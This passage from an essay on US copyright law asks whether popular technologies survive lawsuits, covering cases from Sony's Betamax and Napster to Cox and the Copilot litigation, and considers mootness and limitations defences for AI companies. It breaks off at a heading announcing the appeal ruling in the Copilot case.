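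In the first of these passages, though, the millions of people matter because of what they might be recording. A million people who taped Universal's films without permission would not have helped Sony on this point. The legal test depends on what a machine is capable of, so a recorder with few buyers could pass it. The dissenters also noticed the "if" in Stevens's sentence. The trial judge had made no finding about how much taping was authorised, and sports accounted for only 7.3% of Betamax use.

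Popularity could even have hurt Sony. Under the majority's approach, a copyright owner can successfully challenge a non-commercial use by proving that it would damage the market if it became widespread. The studios could not prove this about time-shifting. The findings also came from the 1978 surveys and the 1979 trial, so they did not reflect the growth in ownership over the five years before the 1984 decision. The trial judge had ruled for Sony on the same facts before most buyers had bought a recorder.

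Stevens also limited the argument about consenting owners, saying that the attitude of other copyright owners would be irrelevant if the studios had sued someone for direct infringement. So an AI company sued by a novelist over its own copying could not defend itself by showing that many other novelists were happy to be copied.

#### The dissent

Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought fair use was meant for people, such as critics and scholars, who use a work to produce something that benefits others, and that a viewer who tapes a film for convenience doesn't do this. He would have required the studios to show only a reasonable possibility of harm, since harm is hard to prove while a technology is new. He thought they had already shown it, because the recorder had created a new market of people willing to pay to watch programmes when they liked, and all the money was going to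 Sony.

Blackmun's criticism of the majority's method bears most on the adoption argument. The majority had worried that a ruling against Sony would take a useful machine away from people doing nothing wrong. Blackmun replied that the majority had confused whether Sony was liable with what a court should order if it was. He said a judge could let the sales continue and award damages or a royalty, and noted that Austria and West Germany already charged makers of recording equipment. Sony might also build recorders that let broadcasters block the taping of particular programmes. He added that even if no good remedy existed, the difficulty "should not affect our interpretation of the statute".

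This seems logically right. The trial judge had said that he would refuse an injunction even if home taping were unlawful, because the Betamax had lawful uses. If one more justice had sided with Blackmun, video recorders would most likely have stayed on sale at a higher price.

#### How close it was

In *Sony v. Universal*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor nearly sided with the studios, as most of the Court appeared to do after the first hearing. Disruptive Competition Project's *The O'Connor Papers*, an article on a technology trade group's blog, quotes her handwritten note that home use "is simply not a productive use". She then had difficulty with Blackmun's draft opinion, began working with Stevens and eventually gave him the fifth vote for Sony. Millions of households owned video recorders both when she leaned against Sony and when she voted for it.

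The same papers show that the number of users probably did matter when the Supreme Court decided whether to hear Sony's appeal, which required the votes of four justices. A clerk advising O'Connor in 1982 listed the use of recorders "by millions of Americans" among the reasons the Court might take the case, though the clerk leaned towards refusing it. O'Connor cast one of exactly four votes to hear it. Without her vote, the appeals court's ruling against Sony would have stood.

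#### What Congress did

While the case was pending, members of Congress introduced bills to exempt home taping and bills to charge for it. Samuelson said in a talk (transcript published as Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics*, 2026) that the subject was so heated that members would walk out to prevent a quorum and block a full discussion. Congress passed neither kind, and American buyers of video recorders never paid a royalty.

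The dispute over taping music ended differently, with a compromise in Congress. Digital audio tape recorders, which could make near-perfect copies, were about to reach American shops in the late 1980s. Sony faced another lawsuit, this time from songwriters and publishers, who had a better argument because people tape music mostly to keep it. Congress's research office had found that four in ten Americans over the age of ten had taped music at home, and Samuelson thought this made a ban on private copying implausible. The 1992 law lets people make non-commercial copies and requires makers of digital audio recorders and blank digital tapes to pay into a fund for copyright owners. The computer industry successfully lobbied to keep hard drives out of the law, so the payments did not apply when people moved their music to computers.

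The 1992 law is better evidence for the adoption argument than *Sony* is, because ordinary people's habits limited what Congress was willing to do. Even so, the law gave copyright owners a payment, which lost most of its value because of an exemption that an industry had requested.

### Google's book search

In 2004 Google began scanning whole libraries so that people could search the text of books. For most books still in copyright, users who search for a phrase see only a few snippets around it. The Authors Guild and a group of publishers sued in 2005.

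In 2008 Google and the authors and publishers suing it proposed a settlement that would have let Google do much more than make books searchable. Google would pay $60 for each book it had already scanned. It could sell subscriptions to the full text of books unless their copyright owners opted out, keeping 37% of the revenue and sending 63% to a registry for authors and publishers. In effect, a private deal would have given Google alone a compulsory licence.

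Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011. He objected that it would release Google from liability for conduct outside the scope of the lawsuit, and that it would reward Google for copying books without permission by giving it a large advantage over competitors. He thought Congress should decide questions of that size.

With the settlement gone, he had to decide whether the scanning was lawful, and in 2013 he ruled that it was fair use. The appeals court in New York agreed in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), mainly because Google had copied the books for a different purpose, which was to let people find which books contain a word or phrase. The judges also looked closely at how Google limited the snippets. Google permanently blocked parts of every book, and even after many searches a researcher could see only about 16% of one, which few people would treat as a substitute for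 buying it.

Samuelson says that by the time of these rulings "everyone was using" Google's book search. The judges valued its usefulness to the public, which is easier to recognise in a popular tool. But the rulings depended on features Google had built into the product. If the company had shown whole chapters, more users would have meant more lost sales. The Authors Guild also argued that Google could have paid for licences, but the courts found this claim too speculative.

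The authors ended up worse off than they would have been under the settlement, because Google owed them nothing for the scans. The Copyright Office later proposed a collective licence for digitised books but dropped it after most responses were hostile.

### Stopping a technology and being paid for it

Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia University, argued instead in *Copyright and control over new technologies of dissemination* (2001) that results like these depend a great deal on what the copyright owners ask for. In her account, courts tend to find no infringement when owners try to eliminate a new way of distributing works that judges do not think harms them, but courts and Congress are more sympathetic when owners ask for a share of the proceeds.

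*Sony* is a good example of the law permitting a widely used technology, since the studios wanted the video recorder off the market but could not prove harm. The laws on piano rolls and cable television are also good examples, because in both Congress refused to let copyright owners stop a technology that people liked and instead made the companies that provided it pay them.

But Williams & Wilkins asked only for money and still narrowly lost. The studios in *Sony* told the Supreme Court that they would accept a royalty, and the majority answered in a footnote that this only showed they were willing to license a monopoly they did not have. In the Google case, the authors had agreed to be paid, and a judge rejected the agreement. Her account therefore describes Congress better than the courts. Congress can set a price, but a court deciding whether something infringes has to rule one way or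 the other, and in both the photocopying and video cases the majority worried that finding infringement would end the practice altogether.

Ginsburg's condition about harm also limits how widely the five victories apply. Napster had tens of millions of users, but it lost in court before a judge who was convinced that it hurt record sales.

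## Widely used services that lost in court

Copyright owners also beat the popular services MP3.com, Napster, Grokster and Aereo in American courts between 2000 and 2014. None of the four lasted much longer as an independent business, although people still do most of what these services let them do.

### MP3.com

On January 12, 2000, the music company MP3.com launched My.MP3.com, a service that let people listen over the internet to CDs they already owned. Home connections were too slow for most people to upload a CD, so the company bought tens of thousands of popular CDs and copied them onto its own servers. Customers proved they owned a CD by putting it in their computer's drive for a few seconds, and could then play the company's copy from any computer with an internet connection.

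The record companies sued that month. On April 28, fifteen weeks after the launch, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in New York ruled against MP3.com. In *UMG Recordings v. MP3.com* (2000), he found that all four fair-use factors favoured the record companies:

- The purpose was commercial, because MP3.com wanted enough subscribers to attract advertising. It was also not transformative, since customers heard the same songs through another medium.
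- The recordings were creative works, which copyright protects most strongly.
- The company copied them whole.
- The copying took over the market for licensing music to online services, which the record companies had already begun to enter.

MP3.com argued that its service could only increase CD sales, because nobody could use it without a CD. Judge Rakoff rejected this argument, saying that increasing CD sales would not entitle the company to take over another market.

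The company also made a version of the adoption argument, saying that its service was useful and that customers would turn to pirates without it. Rakoff replied that copyright is designed to protect owners' property, not consumers' convenience. He thought MP3.com was claiming a right to other people's property "simply because there is a consumer demand for it".

The other four major record companies settled with MP3.com and licensed their music to it, for roughly $20 million each, according to CNNfn's *told to pay label* (2000). Universal went on to a trial over damages. In September 2000 Rakoff ruled that the infringement was wilful, which allowed him to award up to $150,000 per CD. The legal news service Out-Law reported that he thought MP3.com "knew it was entering into dangerous legal territory", and noted that the company had chosen not to disclose its lawyers' advice. He set damages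 at $25,000 per CD, and said some internet companies seemed to believe that "because their technology is somewhat novel, they are somehow immune" from ordinary law.

A lawyer for MP3.com had said that anything above $500 per CD would be a virtual "death sentence". Universal counted 10,000 of its CDs on the servers and MP3.com counted 4,700, so the total could have ranged from about $118 million to $250 million. Streaming Media's *MP3.com to Pay $53.4 million to UMG* reported that the final award was $53.4 million and that Universal then licensed its recordings too. Universal's parent company bought MP3.com in 2001.

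My.MP3.com was only three months old when it lost, so Rakoff never had to consider what would happen if millions of people depended on it. But his reasons would also have applied to a larger service. The finding of wilfulness also shows a risk in Schmidt's advice to let lawyers clean up afterwards, because a company that knowingly launches an infringing service can owe more damages per work.

### Napster

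Napster, which appeared in 1999, let users copy songs from each other's computers. A user installed a free program and put songs in a folder, and the program sent the file names to Napster's servers. The servers stored no music, only an index of the files that people online at that moment were offering. When a user picked a song from the search results, the server sent the internet address of the computer that held it, and the user's computer copied the song directly from there. Because users did the copying, the record companies had to argue that Napster was responsible for other people's infringement.

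Napster planned to grow before earning money. The trial court's opinion, *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2000), describes internal documents in which the company estimated growth of more than 200% a month and forecast 75 million users by the end of 2000. It had no revenue, and its value depended largely on its number of users. Investors put $14.5 million into the company in May 2000, five months after the record companies sued.

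Judge Marilyn Hall Patel granted a preliminary injunction against Napster on July 26, 2000. An expert for the record companies had sampled 1,150 files and found that copyright owners controlled at least 87% of them. Napster pointed to lawful uses, including a programme to promote new artists, but it launched that programme on its website only after the lawsuit began. Its list of new artists included Britney Spears and Nirvana. After the record companies' analyst removed established artists from the list, only 14 of the 1,150 files were by artists still on it.

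Patel also found that Napster reduced CD sales among college students and made it harder for the record companies to sell downloads. She acknowledged the limits of a survey that covered only students. Napster's expert thought file sharing increased sales, but she found his report unreliable.

Napster told Judge Patel that an injunction would put it out of business. She gave this argument little weight and treated the number of users as a reason to act quickly. Users were sharing as many as 10,000 files per second, and she expected people to rush to collect free music before a trial. Because the illegal copying was on an unprecedented scale, she also made Napster responsible for finding a way to comply.

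The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order two days later. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), it upheld most of Patel's reasoning but narrowed the injunction. The judges thought Patel had paid too little attention to Napster's possible future lawful uses. They said that under the 1984 video-recorder ruling, a company is not liable just because people can use its system to infringe.

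The court still found Napster likely to be liable for contributory infringement, because it knew about specific infringing files from a list of more than 12,000 that the record industry had sent it, and had failed to remove them. It also found Napster likely to be vicariously liable, which requires that a company can supervise the infringers and benefits financially from what they do. Napster could block users, and its future income depended on attracting more of them with more music.

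Napster asked to pay a royalty instead of facing an injunction. The court refused, saying this would give the company an "easy out". So a judge doesn't have to follow Blackmun's suggestion in the video-recorder case and let a popular product continue in return for payment. Napster went offline in July 2001, about two years after its release, and filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

### Grokster

Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software and tried to avoid Napster's legal problem. Users' computers searched one another, so neither company ran a central index from which a judge could order it to remove infringing files. The film studios and record companies sued in 2001, and the lower courts ruled for the software companies in 2003 and 2004. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, people had downloaded the programs more than 100 million times.

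The Supreme Court unanimously reversed those rulings in June 2005. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use to infringe copyright, and takes active steps to encourage this, is liable for the infringement that follows, which is called inducement. Both companies had tried to attract former Napster users, and neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files. Both sold advertising, so heavier use brought them more money. The Court said the lack of filtering and the advertising would not have been enough without the other evidence of intent.

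The justices disagreed about whether the video-recorder ruling would have protected the software if there had been no inducement. About 10% of the files were apparently lawful to share. Three justices thought this was enough for protection, three thought the evidence was too weak to settle the point, and the other three did not say.

The large number of users also counted against the companies. The Court reasoned that copyright owners could not realistically sue everyone who used a widely shared product to infringe, so suing its distributor might be their only practical option. Grokster closed that November and agreed to pay $50 million. StreamCast kept litigating and lost in the trial court in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2006). LimeWire, another popular file-sharing program, had been available for ten years when a New York judge found its maker liable for inducement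 in 2010.

### Aereo

Aereo, which launched in New York in March 2012, let people watch broadcast television over the internet for about $8 a month. It kept thousands of tiny antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a programme, the system assigned that person an antenna, recorded a separate copy and streamed it. Aereo said it only rented out equipment and that each stream was a private performance to one person.

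The broadcasters sued Aereo two weeks before its launch. Courts in New York refused to stop the service in 2012 and 2013, but in June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. The majority thought Aereo was very similar to the cable systems that Congress had brought under copyright law in 1976. The justices also said they were not deciding how the law applied to cloud storage, which many more people used than Aereo.

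Aereo suspended its service three days later. It then tried to pay the fees that cable operators pay under their compulsory licence, but a judge refused to let it, and it filed for bankruptcy in November. Aereo had fewer than 80,000 subscribers at the end of 2013, so its defeat shows little about how the Court would treat a service with millions of users.

### Whether judges protect services that people value

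In early 2024, the journalist Timothy Lee and the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann made a more careful version of the adoption argument in *Why The New York Times might win its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*, published in Understanding AI. They mostly warned AI companies to take the suits seriously, but they also expected judges to hesitate before shutting down a valuable product that tens of millions of people used.

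MP3.com and Google, for its book search, both copied huge numbers of works without permission, and both took some care not to replace purchases. Google had a stronger case because a search engine does something different from a book, and because there was hardly any market for book-search licences in 2015. By contrast, record companies were already licensing their music when MP3.com copied it.

Lee and Grimmelmann thought it also mattered that the judges who ruled for Google plainly valued its search engine, while Rakoff saw little worth in MP3.com. MP3.com's founder, Michael Robertson, told Lee and Grimmelmann that Rakoff had been "to say the least unsympathetic". Judges who value ChatGPT may be more willing to accept that training is transformative. Even if they find infringement, they could award small damages or press the parties to settle.

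We can't tell from this comparison whether sympathy made the difference, because the fair-use factors favoured Google anyway. Sympathy probably matters more for damages, where judges have more discretion. Rakoff could have awarded as little as $750 per CD, or about $3.5 million by MP3.com's count of the CDs. A large audience does not guarantee sympathy, and a judge can see it as evidence of harm, as in the Napster case.

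Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, agreed in *A response to Lee and Grimmelmann* that judges would hesitate to shut down a service like ChatGPT. But he thought Napster and MP3.com were poor comparisons for AI training, because both competed with the record companies by offering the same songs. In his view, a process should be fair use if nobody sees the copies it makes and it produces only facts, styles and other things that copyright does not cover. He accepted that this defence weakens if models memorise works and reproduce them.

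Lee and Grimmelmann warned that copying which is fair on a small scale may be unfair on a large commercial one. Sag replied that a fair use often remains fair on a large scale. The Supreme Court treated a parody by the rap group 2 Live Crew as a possible fair use even though it sold millions of copies, and Google's book search was held to be fair use although it was commercial and enormous. Neither side thought scale settles the question, and they differed mainly over whether an AI model is more like a jukebox or a search engine.

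Sag added that if American courts rejected his argument, AI companies could train their models in places such as Japan, Singapore or the European Union and then offer them in the United States. This would depend on the models not containing memorised copies. Even a company with very few users could do it, so this limit on American law has little to do with how widely a tool is used.

### What survives *Cox v. Sony*

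In March 2026 the Supreme Court made it harder to hold companies responsible for their users' infringement. Cox, an internet provider with millions of customers, had received more than 160,000 notices linking its subscribers to alleged infringement such as music piracy. It had sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but the record companies said this was not enough. A jury had awarded them $1 billion, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

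All nine justices agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven, said that contributory liability "cannot rest only on a provider's knowledge of infringement and insufficient action", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). A copyright owner must now show that the company intended infringement, meaning that it either encouraged infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result, but AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a note from an association of intellectual-property lawyers, says Sotomayor wanted to keep broader forms of liability.

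*Cox* does not affect the rulings against MP3.com and Aereo, because the courts found that those companies infringed directly. *Grokster* also survives, since inducement is one of the two remaining routes to contributory liability. Napster lost on two grounds. The first, that it knew about infringing files and did not remove them, is no longer enough for contributory liability. The second, vicarious liability, remains because the Court in *Cox* reviewed only the contributory claim. A service like Napster would probably still lose today, because Napster controlled its index and talked internally about "pushing demand" for pirated music.

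For AI companies, the ruling matters mainly for outputs, since a company that copies books to train a model does the copying itself. Lee and Grimmelmann gave a good example of an output problem. They asked two image generators for an Italian plumber from a video game, without naming a character, and both produced something very like Nintendo's Mario. If Nintendo sued the company over an image like that, it could try several arguments:

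- **Contributory liability** would now be difficult to prove against a general-purpose tool, unless the company had encouraged infringement or built the tool for it. Advertising that promised pictures of famous characters would help Nintendo.
- **Vicarious liability** might work if the company could block such images and profited directly from them. Companies that filter outputs have some control, but Nintendo would also have to show that infringing images helped to attract customers.
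- **Direct liability** would depend on whether the company or the user made the copy.

The last question may become the most important. For direct infringement, many courts require "volitional conduct", roughly meaning that a company must do something itself to cause the copy, beyond running an automatic system that others use. In one case, an appeals court found that a cable company did not directly infringe when its customers recorded programmes on its equipment. The copyright blog Copyhype (2026) argues that asking who pressed the button makes less sense after *Cox*, because courts that excused companies from direct liability had assumed those companies could still be held secondarily liable. It says judges should also consider who designed and operated the system.

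An AI company also seems more involved in infringement than an internet provider. Cox's subscribers found the pirated songs elsewhere, while an AI company chooses its training material, and a user may not know that the output copies anything. But a chatbot with many ordinary uses is plainly not tailored to infringement. Wide adoption may help a company show that such uses exist, though the maker of a less popular chatbot with the same range of uses could make the same argument.

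### Whether the practice won anyway

A defender of the adoption argument can reply that people kept doing what the music services had made popular even after the services lost in court. When Napster closed, people moved to Grokster, LimeWire and other programs. Record companies sued thousands of individuals, and one woman eventually owed $220,000 for sharing 24 songs, but file sharing continued. Ronald Mann, a law professor writing on the site SCOTUSblog, described *Cox* as part of a decades-long effort to stamp out online infringement. In 2011 Apple began selling a service like MP3.com's. It recognised the songs in a customer's collection and let the customer play Apple's copies of them.

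These cases are a strong reply if the claim is only that courts cannot make people give up something they like. But Grokster's software kept working on people's computers after the company closed, and an AI model that people have downloaded would be similarly hard to recall.

The music services that most people came to use had the record companies' permission and paid them. These included Apple's iTunes Store, which opened in 2003, and Spotify, which reached the United States in 2011. By the record industry's figures, American music revenue fell from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in the mid-2010s, then passed $17 billion in 2023, mostly because of streaming. After inflation, revenue in 2023 was still well below the 1999 level.

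The lawsuits probably made paid services easier to establish, since it is hard to sell songs while a large company gives them away. File sharing probably also pushed the record companies to offer single songs cheaply and then whole catalogues for a monthly fee. How much each contributed is unclear. Users got convenient online music, and copyright owners kept the right to charge for it. The original file-sharing companies and their investors lost most of what they had built.

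If AI follows the same path, people will keep using chatbots and image generators, but the lawsuits will determine who gets paid and which companies survive.

### The cases together

The table lists these cases alongside the technologies that courts permitted. The dates are for the main rulings, and the scale figures measure different things.

| Case | Available from | Ruling | Years between | Scale around the ruling | Outcome |
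|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player-piano rolls | 1880s | 1908 | more than 20 | 70,000 to 75,000 instruments (1902) | No infringement; Congress later required payment |
| Cable television | late 1940s | 1968 | about 20 | about 3 million homes | No infringement; Congress later required payment |
| Library photocopying | 1959 | 1973 | 14 | about 85,000 requests a year at one library | Fair use |
| Home video recorder | 1975 | 1984 | 9 | 5 to 9.5 million | Maker not liable |
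| Google's book search | 2004 | 2015 | 11 | more than 20 million books scanned | Fair use |
| MP3.com | 2000 | 2000 | 0.3 | more than 80,000 albums in its database | Infringement; paid damages, bought licences, sold |
| Napster | 1999 | 2000, mostly upheld 2001 | 1 to 2 | tens of millions of users | Injunction; closed |
| Grokster | 2001 | 2005 | 4 | more than 100 million downloads, including StreamCast's | Liable for inducement; closed |
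| Aereo | 2012 | 2014 | 2 | fewer than 80,000 subscribers (2013) | Infringement; closed |
| Cox | 1990s | 2026 | about 30 | millions of subscribers | Not contributorily liable |

The number of users does not separate the winners from the losers. Napster and Grokster lost despite having more users than the video recorder, which won. Time before the ruling seems to separate them better, since every winner had at least nine years and every loser in the table had four or fewer. However, LimeWire, which is not in the table, lost after ten years. The pattern may exist because courts can rule quickly when infringement looks obvious, as it did to Rakoff, while harder cases take longer and defendants win them more often.

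These cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. Most disputes settle, and lawyers tend to settle the ones with predictable results, so the cases that reach the Supreme Court are unusually close. Some companies run out of money first, as ROSS did before the court ruled on its copying. Others never launch because their lawyers advise against it, and some popular products are never sued. People also remember the survivors better. Lee and Grimmelmann noted that far fewer people remember MP3.com than Napster. Counting the rows therefore doesn't give reliable odds for an AI company.

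## When a court treats a lawsuit as moot

The judges who ruled on piano rolls, video recorders and Napster decided whether the companies had broken the law. A court can also end a lawsuit without deciding that, by finding it moot. Federal courts may decide only live disputes, so they must dismiss a moot case even if the defendant broke the law.

Few lawsuits become moot, because the Supreme Court treats a case as moot only when it is "impossible for a court to grant any effectual relief whatever" to the winner. It applied that test in *Chafin v. Chafin* (2013), in which a US Army sergeant and his Scottish wife were fighting over their young daughter. A federal judge in Alabama let the mother take the girl to Scotland, and they left within hours. An appeals court dismissed the father's appeal as moot because it thought it could no longer help him. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because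 an American court could still order the mother to bring the child back, even if she might ignore the order.

A lawsuit is not moot as long as the court could grant a remedy, even one it is unlikely to grant, such as an order shutting down ChatGPT.

### Why a defendant can rarely make a case moot

Most of the plaintiffs suing AI companies want money for past copying, which is enough to keep their cases from becoming moot. If a company copied a novel in 2021, a court can order it to pay in 2027, whatever has happened to the model since. ROSS shut down soon after Thomson Reuters sued it, but the lawsuit went on for more than five years.

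A claim for as little as one dollar in damages can keep a lawsuit from becoming moot. A Georgia college stopped a student, Chike Uzuegbunam, from handing out religious literature, then dropped the policy after he sued. In 2021 eight of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the case could continue, because a court could still award him nominal damages, a token sum for a past violation of his rights.

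A lawsuit that seeks only an injunction is easier to make moot, since the company may stop on its own. But in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court made it difficult for a company to end a case this way. Laidlaw ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina and had repeatedly put more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. Environmental groups sued, and Laidlaw later began to comply and then closed the plant. The Court held that this did not automatically end the case, because a company could otherwise stop, wait for the judge to dismiss the suit and start again. The company had to make it "absolutely clear" that the violations could not reasonably be expected to recur. OpenAI's deletion of two sets of pirated books would therefore probably not end a claim for an injunction by itself, since the company could download the books again.

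A defendant sometimes meets this burden. Nike sued a smaller shoe company, Already, over a trademarked design, and Already asked the court to declare the trademark invalid. Nike then dropped its suit and promised never to sue over Already's existing shoes or similar ones. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), the Supreme Court found the case moot because the promise was permanent and Already could not describe any planned shoe that the promise would not cover. An AI company could in theory make an equally firm promise never to train on an author's books, but it would still face the author's claim for past copying.

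In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a company can't make a case moot by offering a payment that the plaintiff doesn't accept. An advertising company working for the US Navy had sent recruiting text messages to people who had not agreed to receive them. Jose Gomez, who received them, sued on behalf of the whole group. The company offered him $1,503 per message, slightly more than the most he could win, and he let the offer lapse. If such an offer were enough, a company could stop a class action cheaply by offering full payment to the one person leading it. The Court left open what would happen if the company paid the full sum into an account for the plaintiff.

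None of these rulings depended on how popular the defendant's product was. Popularity may even make mootness less likely. A judge might reasonably conclude that an injunction would achieve nothing if the company has abandoned the tool and nobody uses it, but an order to change a tool that millions of people use every day would have a large effect.

### Suing too late

A claim can expire without becoming moot. A copyright owner has three years from when the claim "accrued" to sue, and publicity about a tool can affect that date.

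Most appeals courts apply the discovery rule, which starts the time limit for a copyright suit when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it with reasonable care. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the limit should instead start when the copying happened. In *Warner Chappell v. Nealy* (2024), it assumed that the discovery rule was correct and considered how far back damages could go. While Sherman Nealy was in prison, his former partner licensed music from the record company Nealy had helped to found, and in 2018 Nealy sued over uses going back ten years. Six justices held that if a claim is timely, the owner can recover damages for all of the infringement it covers. The other three thought that the discovery rule almost certainly does not exist in copyright law. If the Court eventually agrees with them, many claims over older AI training will expire.

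A copyright owner who knew about the copying for years can still sue over recent copies. Paula Petrella inherited the rights to a 1963 screenplay about the boxer Jake LaMotta, which she said the film *Raging Bull* had copied. She renewed the copyright in 1991 but did not sue the studio, MGM, until 2009, and then only for infringement since 2006. MGM argued that she had waited unfairly long. In *Petrella v. MGM* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled for her by six votes to three. Each new infringing act starts its own three-year period for suing, and a judge can't use the owner's delay to refuse damages within that period. The majority saw nothing wrong with an owner waiting to see whether an infringement was worth a lawsuit.

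This makes Schmidt's plan riskier. *Petrella* lets the owners wait until his entrepreneur's product succeeds and then sue for the profitable years.

A copyright owner's delay in suing can still affect what a court orders. The Court in *Petrella* gave the example of builders who had allegedly copied an architect's design for a housing development. The owners of the design knew about the plans before construction started, but did not sue until people were living in many of the homes. A judge could refuse to order the homes destroyed. The residents mattered only because the owners had waited, and the owners could still ask for money. If an owner misleads the infringer into believing that it will not sue, the whole claim can fail.

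Because each act starts its own limitations period, training a new model on a book can give the author a new claim even if a claim over an older model has expired. It is less clear whether the author gets a new claim when a company keeps selling access to an old model without copying the book again. That probably depends on whether the model itself contains a copy of the book or reproduces it for users.

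#### Whether a famous tool starts the clock

Under the discovery rule, the company usually argues that the owner should have known about the copying sooner. OpenAI tried this against the New York Times, which sued in December 2023. OpenAI asked Judge Stein to dismiss the claims over copying from before December 2020. It said it was already well known by then that it trained its models on huge amounts of text from the web, and it pointed to the newspaper's own reporting from 2020. In April 2025 Stein refused. OpenAI had the burden of proving that the Times should have known OpenAI was copying its articles, and general reports about how it trained its models did not establish that. OpenAI can raise the defence again with more evidence.

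The argument is stronger for later copying. Almost everybody had heard of ChatGPT by early 2023, and in September 2023 The Atlantic published a tool that let authors search for their books in a pirated collection that Meta and others had used for training. An author who found their novel there that month had until about September 2026 to sue over the training The Atlantic had described, unless something paused the limitations period.

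Anthropic is now making a similar argument against authors who left its settlement to sue on their own, saying that the three-year limit bars their amended claims, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*. Filing a class action normally pauses the time limit for everyone in the proposed class, so the outcome may depend largely on whether the earlier suit covered these authors' current claims.

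This is the best legal support for the idea that a challenge can come too late. But the defence depends on what the owner knew about the copying, not on how many people use the tool. A company that keeps its training data secret can have hundreds of millions of users and still struggle to show that a particular novelist should have known about the copying.

### The programmers' case against Copilot

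*Doe v. GitHub* is a good test of these doctrines because an AI company argued that part of the case was moot. GitHub is a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code. It launched Copilot, its coding assistant, in summer 2021, and a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. The programmers had published their code under open-source licences, which let other people reuse it on certain conditions, usually that any copy keep the author's name and copyright notice. They said that Copilot had been trained on their code and sometimes reproduced it without the name or notice.

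BakerHostetler's *The Copilot Litigation* notes that the programmers never claimed ordinary copyright infringement, so fair use was not the issue. Their main claim relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). One section forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms, with reason to know that this will help somebody infringe. OpenAI (2025) objected in its appeal brief that the claim let the programmers avoid the requirement to register their code with the Copyright Office before seeking statutory damages. The DMCA also allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, which can add up quickly for a tool that constantly produces code.

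Jon Tigar, the judge in California, narrowed the case in stages. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* reports that in May 2023 he dismissed claims that included fraud and interference with contracts. In January 2024 he dismissed the DMCA claim because the programmers had said that Copilot often produced modified versions of their code, and he thought the law covered only identical copies. Courthouse News quoted him as saying they had "effectively pleaded themselves out" of the claim. He let them rewrite it, then dismissed it for good later that year. He kept a claim that the companies had broken the open-source licences. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear an immediate appeal, and the rest of the case stopped.

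#### Whether Copilot had injured them

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which means showing a real injury that the defendant caused and that the court could do something about. A plaintiff who wants an injunction must also show that future injury is likely. Standing requires a real dispute at the start of the lawsuit, and the case becomes moot if that dispute later disappears.

Tigar ruled in 2023 that the programmers could seek an injunction but not damages, because they had not shown Copilot reproducing their own code, according to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024). The programmers then added examples of Copilot doing so, and in January 2024 Tigar allowed three of the five programmers to seek damages.

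On appeal, the programmers' lawyers cited Copilot's wide use as evidence of future injury. The *Appellants' Reply Brief* (Saveri, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites GitHub's own research, which found that about 1% of Copilot's output matched public code. It also cites Copilot's hundreds of millions of daily queries and studies that found verbatim copying was becoming more common. If those figures are right, Copilot's output matches public code at least a million times a day.

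OpenAI answered that the 1% figure covered everybody's code, not these five programmers' code in particular. Their code was a tiny part of the billions of lines used in training. They had also got their examples by typing several lines of their own code into Copilot and letting it continue, which OpenAI called a "made-for-litigation" use. The judges seemed interested in this objection at the hearing in February 2026. Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear* quoted Judge Eric Miller saying the programmers had to show a "nonspeculative, realistic possibility" that Copilot would reproduce their code without credit.

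Other judges have disagreed about similar claims. In 2024 a New York judge dismissed a suit by the news site Raw Story against OpenAI, finding the alleged injury too abstract (Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues, 2026, *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims*). OpenAI had trained on so much text that the judge thought ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat Raw Story's articles. But in a case brought by The Intercept, another news site, Judge Rakoff held in 2025 that removing the copyright information was itself an injury, even if nobody ever saw the resulting copy.

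An AI tool's scale can help either side. A very large training set makes any given answer less likely to contain a particular person's work, while a very large number of users makes it more likely that some answer will.

#### OpenAI's mootness argument

By the time of the appeal, the programmers wanted only an injunction on the DMCA claim, which would require Copilot to include authors' names and licence terms when it reproduced their code. They had also begun to argue that the companies had removed this information while preparing the code for training. OpenAI said this claim was moot because the training was over and an order about Copilot's future output could not undo the removal.

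The programmers' lawyers quoted the Supreme Court's test that a case is moot only when a court can't grant "any effectual relief". They said Copilot repeated the harm whenever it produced the programmers' code without their names, and that GitHub was still training on new code. They also cited a case in which an injunction could help because the government still held the plaintiff's data.

OpenAI had a reasonable point about the order the programmers had requested, since adding names to Copilot's output would not reverse the earlier removal. But this was a weakness in how they had framed their case. OpenAI's argument would have been much weaker if the programmers had still been seeking damages on that claim, or had asked the court to order the companies to delete the training copies. The argument also did not depend on Copilot having many users, since the training would be finished even if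 nobody used it.

#### The ruling

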